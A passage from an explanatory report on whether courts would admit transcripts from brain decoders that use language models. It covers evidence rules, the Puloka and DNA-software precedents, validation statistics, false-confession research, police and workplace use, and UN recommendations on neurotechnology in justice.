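The judges also noted that recognition does not prove guilt. A bystander who witnessed a murder could recognise the details as well as the murderer could, and a suspect might have learned them from news reports. In June 2025, the Supreme Court reaffirmed the ban on compulsory testing in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar*, a case about narcoanalysis. It added that even a voluntary test could not be the only basis for a conviction.

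### Would a better test be admissible?

Judges had several reasons for excluding these tests, and more accurate technology would remove only some of them.

| Reason for exclusion | Cases | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown error rate in real cases, and no agreed standards | *Semrau* | Realistic studies in which researchers know the right answer |
| No general acceptance among scientists | *Semrau*, *Smith*, and *Corestaff* as a second reason | Evidence that persuades the field |
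| A result that covers all the answers together | *Semrau* | A test that works on single questions |
| A secret test that the defendant could discard | *Semrau* | Notice to the other side and agreed questions |
| The jury's role in deciding whom to believe | *Corestaff*, and *Semrau* in part | A change in the law |
| No conscious control over the response | *Selvi* | A change in the law |

The decision in *Semrau* rested mainly on reliability, and reliability was the stated ground in *Smith*, so a much better test could lead to a different result in similar cases. Higher laboratory scores alone would not be enough, because the judges were mainly concerned with whether those scores applied to a frightened defendant and an old event.

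In *Corestaff*, even a perfect test would have been inadmissible. Accuracy might even strengthen Miller's objection, because a machine that reliably detected lies would leave jurors little to decide about a witness. This reasoning has less authority in federal courts. Pham cited the US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Scheffer* for the concern about the jury's role, but only four of the nine justices had joined that part of the opinion. The Sixth Circuit shared the concern but still expected that some future technology might be admissible.

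Recognition tests may avoid the problem. Meixner argues that they show only whether someone knows a detail of the crime, and leave the jury to decide whether that person is telling the truth. The jury would also have to decide how the person learned the detail, which no recognition test can establish. India's rule would exclude the result however accurate the test, because the rule is based on the person's lack of control over the response.

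## Would a decoded transcript be admitted, and what should it have to prove?

An American judge who applied the Federal Rules of Evidence carefully would exclude a decoder's transcript of a suspect's thoughts. Brain-based lie detection failed in court largely because nobody knew how often it was wrong outside the laboratory. Decoders' error rates there are also unknown, and the words a prosecutor wants to use as evidence may have come from a language model rather than the suspect.

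### The Daubert factors applied to a decoder

Researchers can test a decoder on a story that someone heard or a sentence that someone silently repeated from a screen. They can't test it on spontaneous thoughts, which are mostly what investigators would want, so the method fails the testability factor when used on them.

Decoders do better on peer review, since leading journals have published papers on several of them. But Wang and Ji's EEG decoder also appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, two years before other researchers showed that it did just as well on random numbers as on EEG recordings. A judge should therefore also look for published results from testing the decoder on noise.

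The error rate is the hardest factor to satisfy. Langleben and Moriarty (2012), in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection*, call the "known error rate" the key concept linking the legal and scientific standards. They point out that the meaning of a positive result depends on both the test's accuracy and how common liars are among the people tested. They recommend controlled clinical trials to settle whether fMRI lie detection works.

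A court needs to know how often a decoder writes an incriminating sentence when the person was thinking something else. The usual scores, such as word error rate, don't measure this, and no published study seems to have done so.

The field also has no agreed forensic standards for how much weight the prior should have, which language model to use, what its prompt may contain or how many times an examiner may rerun the search. Two laboratories could follow their normal practice and produce different transcripts from the same scan.

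General acceptance depends on how the judge frames the claim. Most neuroscientists would accept that brain recordings contain information about language, and many that implants can restore communication, but very few would accept a transcript as a record of what a silent suspect was thinking.

### What changed in Rule 702

The December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 wrote the more-likely-than-not standard into the rule's text. It was meant to stop judges from admitting evidence that doesn't meet the standard and letting the opposing lawyer attack it in cross-examination, as some might be tempted to do with the transcript.

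The standard was not new. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, writes that the rule-makers spelled it out because many courts and litigants had treated the requirements as questions of weight, which a jury decides after hearing the evidence. Leaving a decoder's reliability to the jury would be especially risky, because jurors would see the transcript but could not tell which words came from the brain.

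The amendment also changed the last requirement, so the expert's opinion must now reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. Even if an expert could show that a scan contained some information about the topic of a thought, that would not entitle the expert to tell the jury that the defendant thought the exact words in the transcript.

### When nobody calls an expert

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it might not cover a police officer who runs a commercial decoder, knows nothing about how it works and reads out what it printed. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. A judge could still exclude such testimony under Rule 403, which covers unfairly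 prejudicial or misleading evidence, but would not have to examine the software first.

The federal committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reprints the version the committee published in August 2025, which applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

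Furman describes the response to the rule as mixed. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought the rule addressed a problem that didn't exist yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

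In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but decided not to advance it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. It requires notice to the other side and, normally, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it also took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was at least three years from taking effect.

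The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to examine whether the rule was necessary at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The explanatory note to the new draft is still a useful guide for a judge. It recommends asking whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances close enough to the case, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find the method unreliable. Validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome this, but no decoder of private thoughts has such studies.

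The same committee is holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. If one party presented evidence that generative AI had fabricated an item "in whole or in part", the party offering the item would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The drafters had fake recordings in mind, but a defence lawyer could argue that a transcript presented as someone's thoughts is partly fabricated if the decoder writes similar sentences from noise.

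### Whose statement is a decoded sentence?

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. The federal rules define a statement as something a person intended to assert. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that a marker and coordinates Google Earth had automatically placed on a satellite image were not hearsay, because a program had generated them.

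A decoded sentence fits this scheme badly. The person produced the brain activity, but the words were chosen by a language model that had no information about the events. If the thought was private, the person also did not intend to assert anything to anyone.

A prosecutor would probably call the decoded sentence the defendant's own statement, since the rules allow a party to use an opponent's statements against them. This assumes that the defendant produced those words, which is the point in dispute. If the sentence is machine output, hearsay law may not apply, and admission should depend on whether the decoder is reliable. Furman reports that the committee takes this view of AI output generally, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin disagrees and proposes a solution within hearsay law.

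A court should consistently apply whichever view it takes. A prosecutor should not be able to get the transcript admitted as the output of a scientific instrument and then read it to the jury as a confession.

Treating a decoded memory as a statement would cause more difficulty if it came from a witness. One exception to the hearsay rule admits statements about a person's current state of mind, such as a plan or a fear, but it generally doesn't cover a statement of memory used to prove the fact remembered. The exception therefore wouldn't cover a witness's decoded thought "I left the bag by the river" if a party used it to prove where the witness left the bag.

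An Arizona appeals court has considered a related problem, an AI video in which a dead man's likeness spoke invented words. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation, and Pelkey's sister played the video at the sentencing. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the likeness introduced itself as a recreation and then spoke in the first person, with lines such as "I believe in forgiveness". In September 2026 the appeals court upheld the conviction but threw out the 10.5-year sentence because the trial judge had relied on the video, which was unreliable.

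*Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes the court's concern about "undue emotional weight" in its headline. Everyone in the courtroom knew software had generated the video, and an experienced judge relied on it anyway. A warning that a language model wrote part of a transcript might not protect a defendant much either.

#### Confronting the people behind the decoder

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. A defendant whose own brain was scanned gains nothing from cross-examining himself, so the right matters mainly for questioning the people who recorded the scan, wrote the prompt and chose the decoder's settings.

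In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a drug-test case, the US Supreme Court held that an expert who testifies about an absent analyst's test may not pass on the analyst's statements to the jury if the analyst made them for use in a prosecution. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether the expert may still rely on the analyst's report without disclosing it, and that most seem not to allow it. A prosecutor with a decoded transcript would therefore be wise to call the person who ran the decoder. The defence could ask that person about discarded runs and case details in the prompt, but questioning would not reveal why the language model produced one word rather than another.

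### Are brain data physical or testimonial?

The Fifth Amendment prevents the government from compelling someone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. The Supreme Court applies this protection to testimonial evidence, which discloses what is in a person's mind, but not to physical evidence. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), it allowed police to have a doctor take blood from a man in hospital after a car crash. In *Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990), it ruled that a jury could hear a drunk-driving suspect's slurred speech, but not his reply when an officer asked for the date of his sixth birthday.

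A prosecutor would compare a brain scan to a blood sample, because the scanner measures blood oxygen or voltage and the person need not speak. A defence lawyer would reply that the prosecutor wants those measurements only for the words that can be decoded from them.

The defence argument seems better, partly because a transcript helps to prove guilt only if it discloses what the defendant was thinking, which makes it much like the answer in *Muniz*. If the words came from the language model, the transcript discloses nothing about the defendant and the jury has no reason to hear it. The court in *Schmerber* also suggested that a lie detector, although it measures the body, may draw out responses that are "essentially testimonial". That remark was not part of the ruling, so it does not bind later courts.

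The prosecutor could still find some support in *Doe v. United States* (1988), which described testimonial evidence as a communication that relates a factual assertion or discloses information. A decoded stray thought discloses information, but it isn't obviously a communication. Appeals courts have disagreed even about the much simpler case of unlocking a phone with a thumbprint. One ruled in 2024 that police could make a man unlock his phone this way because it took no mental effort, and another ruled in 2025 that a compelled thumbprint was testimonial because it revealed the person's control of the phone. A judge who followed the 2024 ruling could still treat a decoder differently, because it needs the person's mental activity.

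Recordings that already exist are at greater risk. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not protect the contents of voluntarily created documents, because the government did not compel anyone to write them. A prosecutor could make the same argument about recordings that a patient's implant stored for medical reasons. But the patient never wrote down any thoughts, and the incriminating text would exist only after the government ran a decoder. American courts have not yet decided this question, though India's Supreme Court has barred compulsory brain-wave tests.

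### Puloka and the invented pixels

Courts have more experience with software that fills in missing details in a picture. In *State v. Puloka*, a triple-homicide case in Washington State, a bystander's iPhone had captured about ten seconds of blurred footage of the shooting. The defence wanted to show jurors a version that a filmmaker had sharpened with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the defence claimed the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation before he fired in self-defence.

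The filmmaker did not know what videos the program had learned from, or whether it used generative AI. A forensic video analyst testified for the prosecution that the program had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold, altered shapes and colours, and removed information from the original. Older methods of enlarging an image calculate each new pixel with a published formula, so another analyst can reproduce the result.

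Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* describes the March 2024 ruling, in which the judge applied the Frye test of general acceptance and excluded the enhanced video. The judge found that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model ‘thinks’ should be shown". He also held that the video failed the state's version of Rule 702, and that the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighed any value it had. The trial went ahead with the original footage, and the jury convicted Puloka.

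The program's popularity with filmmakers did not help because, as Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains, the judge decided that the relevant scientific community was forensic video analysts. A company offering a decoded transcript could likewise point to thousands of satisfied users of a typing device, and a judge could reply that their satisfaction is weak evidence that the device can read an unwilling suspect's thoughts.

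Like Topaz, a language model decoder adds plausible details it learned elsewhere. Resch cites a 2024 proof that the more realistic an image restoration program makes its output look, the more uncertain that output must become as a record of the true scene. The proof concerns images, so we can't apply its numbers to text, but readers of decoded sentences face a similar trade-off between fluency and fidelity.

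The court lost little by excluding the enhanced video because jurors could watch the original, but they couldn't read a brain scan. For decoders that first estimate letters or sounds, the closest thing to the original video is the output before the language model corrects it, with the probability of each letter or sound. A court could require the expert to show this first. An fMRI decoder that has a language model write every candidate sentence has no uncorrected output to show, which is a good reason to treat its text with more suspicion.

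*Puloka* is a trial-court ruling and does not bind other courts. It also concerned evidence offered by the defence, so it gives defendants little reason to hope that judges will relax the rules for them.

### The fight over DNA software

Courts have often admitted the output of complex software when researchers could check it against known answers. Crime-scene DNA may come from several people, and programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate how much more probable the mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if someone else did. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) used software conclusions about DNA as its example when the federal committee first backed a rule on machine-generated evidence.

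Defendants have repeatedly asked for the source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a man accused of murder could have his experts inspect TrueAllele's code, under an order protecting the company's secrets, before the trial judge decided whether its results were reliable. The developer had said that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. But in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele and rejected the argument that the source code was itself a witness the defendant had a right to confront. The developer had testified and answered questions.

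Access to code can reveal problems that ordinary testing misses. After a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its own DNA program in 2016, a defence expert found that the program discarded data in some cases without telling the user.

The defence would need much more than the decoder's source code. It would need the language model's weights, the billions of numbers learned during training, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on them. It would also need the original recording, the prompt, the settings and every discarded run. If the decoder used a commercial language model over the internet, the company might have changed or withdrawn the model before the trial, and nobody could then reproduce the transcript.

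Testing has mattered at least as much as access. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed STRmix evidence, relying partly on a study in which the program correctly excluded about 99 percent of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a DNA mixture. A comparable study of decoders would need many recordings of people known not to be thinking the incriminating sentence.

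Validation must also be local, as a 2016 New York murder case shows. Two DNA analysis programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, gave different answers about the same sample, and the judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that processed the sample had not done its own validation of the program. Decoders' performance varies between brains at least as much as DNA programs' performance varies between laboratories, so a decoder needs to be tested on the defendant's own brain.

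DNA programs also report their results in a more useful form, a likelihood ratio that compares two explanations. A decoder that did the same would report how much better the scan fitted the alleged sentence than a specific alternative, instead of printing a sentence that jurors might assume was right.

### What a test on one person should include

No court has adopted a standard procedure for validating a decoder on a defendant. The procedure below is based on known ways that decoders fail. A team independent of both the prosecution and the decoder's maker would carry it out, using the same equipment that was used for the disputed reading.

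1. The team fixes the decoder version, prompt and settings in advance, along with a rule for deciding which outputs count as incriminating. It keeps every output.
2. The person draws cards at random and silently says the sentence on each. The operators don't see the cards. Some describe the alleged act, some describe a similar but innocent event, and others are about something unrelated.
3. The team runs the decoder on noise and on recordings that belong to other cards. It counts how often an incriminating sentence appears anyway.
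4. It runs the language model alone, with the same prompt, to find out what it would write about nobody in particular.
5. It repeats the search with different random starting points and at least one other language model, and discloses all the transcripts. It also scores close alternatives directly, such as "I left the bag" and "she left the bag".
6. Neither the prompt nor any extra training text contains facts about the case, and the operator doesn't know what the police suspect.

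The fifth step uses close alternatives to check for mistakes like the one in the car story, where the decoder changed who did what.

The cards test deliberate inner speech, so good results would not show that the decoder can read a spontaneous memory. A defendant could also sabotage the test by thinking about something else. The prosecution would then have no evidence that the decoder works on the defendant, and the judge should exclude the transcript.

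#### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the person draws 20 innocent cards and the decoder never produces an incriminating sentence. It is tempting to conclude that the error rate is close to zero. But if the true rate of false incrimination were e, the chance of 20 clean trials would be (1 − e)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A decoder that falsely incriminates people 14 percent of the time would pass all 20 trials about once in 20 attempts. An error-free run of 20 trials therefore gives a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 14 percent on the false incrimination rate. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would take 59 trials without an error, and lowering it to 1 percent would take 299. These figures assume that the trials are independent and that the decoder works as well in the trials as it does during questioning, when the person may be tired and frightened.

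### What an incriminating sentence is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in validation trials a decoder writes a particular incriminating sentence 80 percent of the time when the person thought it and 20 percent of the time when they did not. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Suppose also that, before the scan, the other evidence suggests a one in ten chance that the suspect would have this thought (odds of 1 to 9). If the decoder then writes the sentence, multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31 percent that the suspect had the thought.

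Now suppose an investigator adds a summary of the case to the prompt. The decoder still writes the sentence 80 percent of the time when the person thought it, but the rate when the person did not think it rises to 60 percent because the police theory in the summary influences the language model's output. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.33, and the probability that the person thought the sentence falls to 13 percent.

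| | No case facts in the prompt | Case facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects who had the thought | 10 | 10 |
| Incriminating sentences from them | 8 | 8 |
| Suspects who did not have the thought | 90 | 90 |
| Incriminating sentences from them | 18 | 54 |
| Share of incriminating sentences that are correct | 8 of 26 (31%) | 8 of 62 (13%) |

A juror who heard only that the decoder was "80 percent accurate" might believe there was an 80 percent chance that the suspect had the thought. The transcript produced with the case summary would probably look more convincing because it would match the other evidence in more detail, and the jury would then count the police theory twice.

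The reading would need a likelihood ratio of 81 to raise the probability from 10 to 90 percent. With a hit rate of 80 percent, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 percent, and supporting that figure would take roughly 300 trials without a false positive.

Even a perfectly accurate transcript would not show whether the thought was true. A person accused of leaving a bag by the river will probably think about it whether or not they did it. Suppose 90 percent of guilty suspects and 60 percent of innocent ones would silently say a sentence about leaving the bag there during questioning. Guilty suspects would then be only 1.5 times as likely to say it, so decoding the sentence would raise a 10 percent probability of guilt to about 14 percent.

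### The case for letting some decoder evidence in

A complete ban would also have drawbacks. A defendant needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, so evidence too weak to support a conviction might still properly help prevent one. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), a woman charged with killing her husband remembered after hypnosis that the gun had gone off without her finger on the trigger. An expert then found that the gun was defective and could fire that way. The Supreme Court ruled that Arkansas could not automatically bar her from testifying about memories that hypnosis had brought back.

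The ruling protected her right to give her own account in person, where the prosecutor could question her. A defendant who wants to introduce a machine's reading is closer to the airman in *United States v. Scheffer*, who had passed a polygraph but lost when the Supreme Court upheld a rule excluding polygraph results. Hearsay is another obstacle, because the rule that lets prosecutors use a defendant's own statements does not let the defendant introduce them.

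If a judge considered an exculpatory reading, the defence should meet the same conditions as the prosecution. It should give notice before the test, disclose every result and let the prosecution observe, so that it can't keep scanning until the decoder produces a denial. The physical evidence in *Rock* is also a helpful model. If a decoded thought led investigators to an overlooked recording or receipt, the recording or receipt would matter much more than the thought.

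A paralysed witness who communicates through an implant has a far better claim to have a decoded transcript admitted. This witness is trying to speak, can reject a wrong sentence and can be cross-examined. Courts already accept testimony through interpreters, who must be qualified and promise to translate truthfully. Refusing to hear the witness because a computer does the interpreting could leave crimes against severely disabled people unpunished.

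Courts have run into difficulty with the interpreter comparison before. In *Matter of Luz P.* (1993), a New York appeals court treated facilitated communication as a kind of interpretation, so a lower court could consider it without general scientific acceptance if a practical test showed that the child could communicate this way. The court was right to emphasize testing. For an implant, a court could ask the witness about pictures or facts that the operator doesn't know, and check the answers before the testimony begins.

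The language model would need limits as well. If it received the lawyer's question, it would favour answers that usually follow such a question, so the system should decode the answer without access to the question. The witness should confirm each sentence with a separate signal that involves no language model, such as a nod or an eye movement. A low average error rate is not a sufficient safeguard. The best typing implant gets about one word in 60 wrong, which is excellent for conversation, but in testimony the error could be a wrong name or a missing "not".

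The court should also keep a record of the letters or sounds the implant detected before correction, so that the other side can check a disputed answer. That record might contain inner speech the witness never meant to share, so a judge could have an independent expert examine the disputed parts and give the lawyers only what is relevant to the confirmed answers.

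## What protects people where no judge screens the result?

The rules of evidence protect a defendant only once someone offers a result in court. Police could show a suspect a decoded transcript during questioning, and an employer could dismiss a worker over one, without asking a judge whether the decoder works. If the suspect then confesses, the prosecutor can use the confession and leave the transcript out.

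A judge may still have to decide whether the confession was voluntary, but that is a different question from whether the decoder was right. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), police had falsely told a murder suspect that his cousin had confessed. The US Supreme Court let the suspect's own confession stand, treating the lie as one relevant circumstance among several. In 2021, Illinois became the first state to restrict such deception of minors, and others have followed. But the Illinois law covers knowing deception, which does not include presenting a false transcript that the officer believes.

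Searches get a little more scrutiny, because a judge must normally approve a warrant. But at that stage the judge hears only from the police, who can rely on material that would be inadmissible at trial. In *Bennett v. City of Grand Prairie* (1989), a federal appeals court declined to bar magistrates from considering polygraph results when deciding whether there is probable cause. A decoded sentence about a bag by the river could presumably support a warrant too.

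### How a false result can produce a confession

*The social psychology of false confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996) describes an experiment with 75 students. Each student was warned that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer, then typed letters that a woman read aloud. After a minute the computer crashed, and the experimenter falsely accused the student of pressing the key. At first, all the students denied it.

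In about half of the cases, the woman, who was working with the researchers, then said she had seen the student do it. She also read the letters either slowly or fast, so that some students had more reason to doubt their memory. The experimenter asked each student to sign a confession. Afterwards, the researchers listened to how the students explained the incident to a stranger and asked them to reconstruct what had happened.

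| Condition | Signed the confession | Seemed to believe it | Invented details to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow typing, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast typing, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow typing, false witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast typing, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

The students risked only an angry phone call from a professor, and anyone might hit the wrong key by accident. People would presumably resist more if accused of murder. But a murder suspect may also face many hours of pressure, while the experiment took minutes.

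Even a promise of evidence can have this effect. In *Inside interrogation*, Perillo and Kassin (2011) told some participants, as a bluff, that the computer had recorded their keystrokes and that someone would check the record later. The bluff made innocent people more likely to sign a confession, and some explained that they expected the record to clear them. An innocent suspect might agree to a brain scan for the same reason, and would then have to explain whatever text the decoder produced.

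Failed lie detector tests have had similar effects in real cases. In 1973, police in Connecticut told 18-year-old Peter Reilly that a polygraph showed he had killed his mother. He came to doubt his memory and signed a confession, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Prosecutors dropped the case after evidence emerged that he had been elsewhere. In 1998, police in California told 14-year-old Michael Crowe that he had failed a voice stress test about his sister's murder. He said he must have killed her but could not remember it. Laboratory tests later found her blood on another person's clothing, and a judge declared Crowe factually innocent.

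Unlike a polygraph, which gives only a verdict, a decoder would produce a first-person sentence with details that the suspect might repeat. The confession would then seem to confirm the transcript. *The Substance of False Confessions* (Garrett, 2010) examined 40 confessions by people whom DNA evidence later cleared. All but two contained specific details of the crime, which these people could hardly have known unless someone had told them. If an investigator had put a summary of the case in the decoder's prompt, the police theory could pass into the transcript and then into the confession, and the three would look like separate pieces of evidence.

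A defendant can tell the jury how police obtained a confession, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Crane v. Kentucky* (1986). But to do so, the defendant may have to reveal that a machine appeared to read a guilty thought in their brain.

### Which brain tests do police use?

The best-documented police use is in India. BEOS has played a part in hundreds of prominent investigations there, including into murder, rape and terrorism, according to *Антиутопия близко* (2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times report. India's Supreme Court has banned compulsory tests, but the trade publication Inside BCI (2026) notes that some suspects ask for BEOS, hoping to clear their names.

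Dubai police announced in 2021 that they had used a brain-wave recognition test in a murder investigation at a warehouse, showing workers there pictures connected with the crime. Japanese police carry out thousands of recognition tests a year, but theirs measure sweating, breathing and heartbeat instead of brain activity.

None of these tests produces text. Topildiev (2026) describes brain fingerprinting as showing whether specific information is present in memory. BEOS classifies a person's response to statements an examiner wrote. No police force or security agency is publicly known to use a decoder that turns a suspect's brain activity into sentences.

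A recognition test can't confabulate a sentence, but an officer can easily turn its result into one. If the test shows that a suspect's brain responded to a statement about arsenic, the officer may tell the suspect, "Your brain remembers buying the arsenic." A text decoder would turn the response into a claim like this automatically, and nobody in the room might notice.

### What does the UN Secretary-General recommend?

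UN Secretary-General António Guterres devoted a report to these uses in August 2026. *Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/81/351) responds to a December 2024 request from the General Assembly. The previous report in the series, from 2024, gave neurotechnology only a short section, according to Inside BCI.

Guterres accepts that neurotechnology has promising medical and assistive uses, but he worries that tools and data developed for medicine are moving into investigations, courts and prisons without suitable safeguards. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) quotes his warning about brain signals being "treated as direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness". Treating a decoder's output as a transcript of someone's thoughts would be one such mistake.

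The report also covers data that people give away long before any investigation, through EEG headsets sold for gaming, wellness and productivity. Governments could obtain these recordings or introduce them as evidence. According to The New York Times, a Neurorights Foundation review of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies found that more than half reserved the right to share users' data with third parties.

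Guterres lists other risks, including wrongful arrest, ill-treatment and unfair trials, and is particularly concerned about marginalised groups. But according to the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler’s research on neuroscientific evidence in law*, Guterres also found that Canadian courts have considered neuroscientific evidence in criminal and civil cases without treating it as decisive.

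He makes ten recommendations to governments. Inside BCI describes the one on coercion in detail. States should prohibit compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the justice system, including:

- brain-based detection of deception
- tools that predict what a person will do
- decoders that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories
- neuromodulation, which alters brain activity
- arbitrary or unlawful surveillance of people's mental states

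The ban's wording on decoders covers systems that *claim* to read thoughts, so an interrogator could not escape it by admitting that the decoder's output is mostly made up. A ban limited to systems that really do read thoughts would miss the ones most likely to produce false accusations.

When people agree to a test, Guterres wants their consent to be free, prior, informed, explicit and revocable. They should be told the risks and have an independent lawyer of their choosing and a way to seek redress. He also wants any claimed consent to be closely scrutinized, because someone in custody is under pressure even if nobody threatens them. The right to withdraw consent is of limited use here, because officers can't forget a damaging transcript they have already read.

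Another recommendation would require independent scientific review of brain-based evidence before a court admits it. Reviewers would consider whether the method is valid, reliable and reproducible, its known limitations, and whether it suits the setting and the kind of person tested. Scores from a cooperative volunteer listening to audiobooks would not show that the method suits a frightened suspect.

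However, the requirement applies only to evidence offered in court. Suppose a suspect agrees to a scan, sees a false transcript and confesses. The prosecutor offers only the confession, so the scientific review never takes place. Guterres also wants courts to exclude neural data that the authorities obtained through torture, ill-treatment or violations of freedom of thought, but a spoken confession isn't neural data. He recommends that any lawful use come with oversight, monitoring and public reporting, which might eventually expose a pattern of such cases. A simple remedy would be to require the same validation before police may use a test in questioning.

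None of this binds governments, and the recommendations have no timetable. Claudia Fuentes Julio, a senior UN human rights official, presented the report to a General Assembly committee on 15 October 2026. Klawans (2026) reassures readers in *The UN warns about 'mind-reading' technology* that their inner thoughts are "mostly safe for now". That fairly describes what decoders can recover, but a decoder can produce a false reading without access to anyone's inner thoughts.

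The Australian Human Rights Commission goes further, recommending a moratorium on neurotechnology in criminal justice until Australia's law reform commission has held an inquiry. The moratorium would cover voluntary tests as well as coercive ones, but it too is only a recommendation.

### Have INTERPOL and the UN crime office reached a result?

INTERPOL and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) have been preparing guidance for police and courts. They invited experts to submit up to 2,000 words each by 10 November 2025. The suggested topics included current and potential uses, criminal misuse, legal grey zones and even the definition of neural data.

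INTERPOL said the finished assessment would appear at the UN crime congress in Abu Dhabi in April 2026, but the United Nations later gave the congress dates as 26 September to 1 October. The two organisations do not appear to have published the assessment, and INTERPOL's project page still gives the April date. Neurotechnology may not be a pressing matter for INTERPOL, which lists digital forensics, drones, and the risks of AI and synthetic media as its Innovation Centre's three priorities for 2026.

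An event that the two bodies hosted in Vienna in 2025 gives some idea of what police are hearing. Pirate Parties International's *Reflections from the 34th Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice* reports that speakers promoted wearable devices that decode meaning from brain waves and suggested that these might exceed 95 percent accuracy in lie detection within three years. Pirate Parties International campaigns against these uses, so its account may be unsympathetic. The forecast is far more optimistic than the published evidence on EEG decoders.

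Even 95 percent accuracy would be poor for screening. If 20 of 1,000 people tested were lying, a device that correctly classified 95 percent of liars and 95 percent of honest people would flag 19 liars and 49 honest people. Others at the event objected that, with a 5 percent error rate, the wrong person could be convicted or exonerated.

### What do employers measure?

Workplace EEG devices are mostly designed to detect tiredness or loss of attention. The Australian company SmartCap developed a headband for truck drivers and miners that uses EEG to estimate how well the wearer can resist falling asleep, and gives a warning when the risk is high. Emotiv, a US company, has marketed earbuds that turn EEG into scores for attention and stress.

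*Forget the Facebook leak* (Chen, 2018), an article in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that factories and a state power company in China had put EEG sensors in workers' caps. A researcher on one such project said managers responded to a warning by giving the worker a day off or a less critical post. The power company attributed a large rise in profits to the system, but profits are not evidence that the system correctly identified anyone's mental state.

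Sleepiness measurably changes EEG, so a fatigue alarm has a sounder basis than a thought decoder. It is less certain that the alarm works for a particular driver in a moving truck. In *Look before you (s)leep*, Dawson, Searle and Paterson (2014) reviewed fatigue detection technologies for road transport, including methods that don't use EEG. They found that none was validated well enough to manage an individual's fatigue in real time by itself, though several could be useful as part of a wider safety programme. Newer devices may have improved, but a buyer should still ask for results from people who do the same job and whose data were not used to train the device.

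Repeated measurement also makes small error rates matter. Suppose a hypothetical headset checks a driver once a minute and wrongly reports fatigue in 1 percent of checks. It would give about six false alarms in a ten-hour shift. These are a nuisance if each alarm only suggests a break, and perhaps an acceptable one if the headset helps prevent a crash, but the same error rate could do serious harm if a manager uses the monthly total to decide who keeps their job.

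There is no documented case of an employer decoding workers' brain activity into text. Doing so would be of little use at present, because Brain2Qwerty with EEG got about two-thirds of characters wrong even when people were typing, and employers can already log keystrokes. Decoding unspoken opinions would be more attractive to some employers, but that remains a prospect. A vendor could still sell such a product before it worked, because the language model would make the output look plausible.

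### May an American employer require a headset?

Suppose a delivery company asks its drivers to wear EEG headsets that warn of fatigue. Then money goes missing from a depot, and the company considers using the headsets to find out who took it.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from requiring, requesting or suggesting that a worker take a lie detector test. They also may not punish anyone for refusing a test, or use the results of one. The Act defines a lie detector as a polygraph, voice stress analyser or similar device whose results are used to give a "diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual".

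A fatigue alarm does not assess honesty, so the Act does not stop the company from requiring it. The Americans with Disabilities Act may prevent this in some cases, because it limits medical examinations of employees to those that are job-related and necessary for the business. A company could justify testing heavy-truck drivers much more easily than testing accountants.

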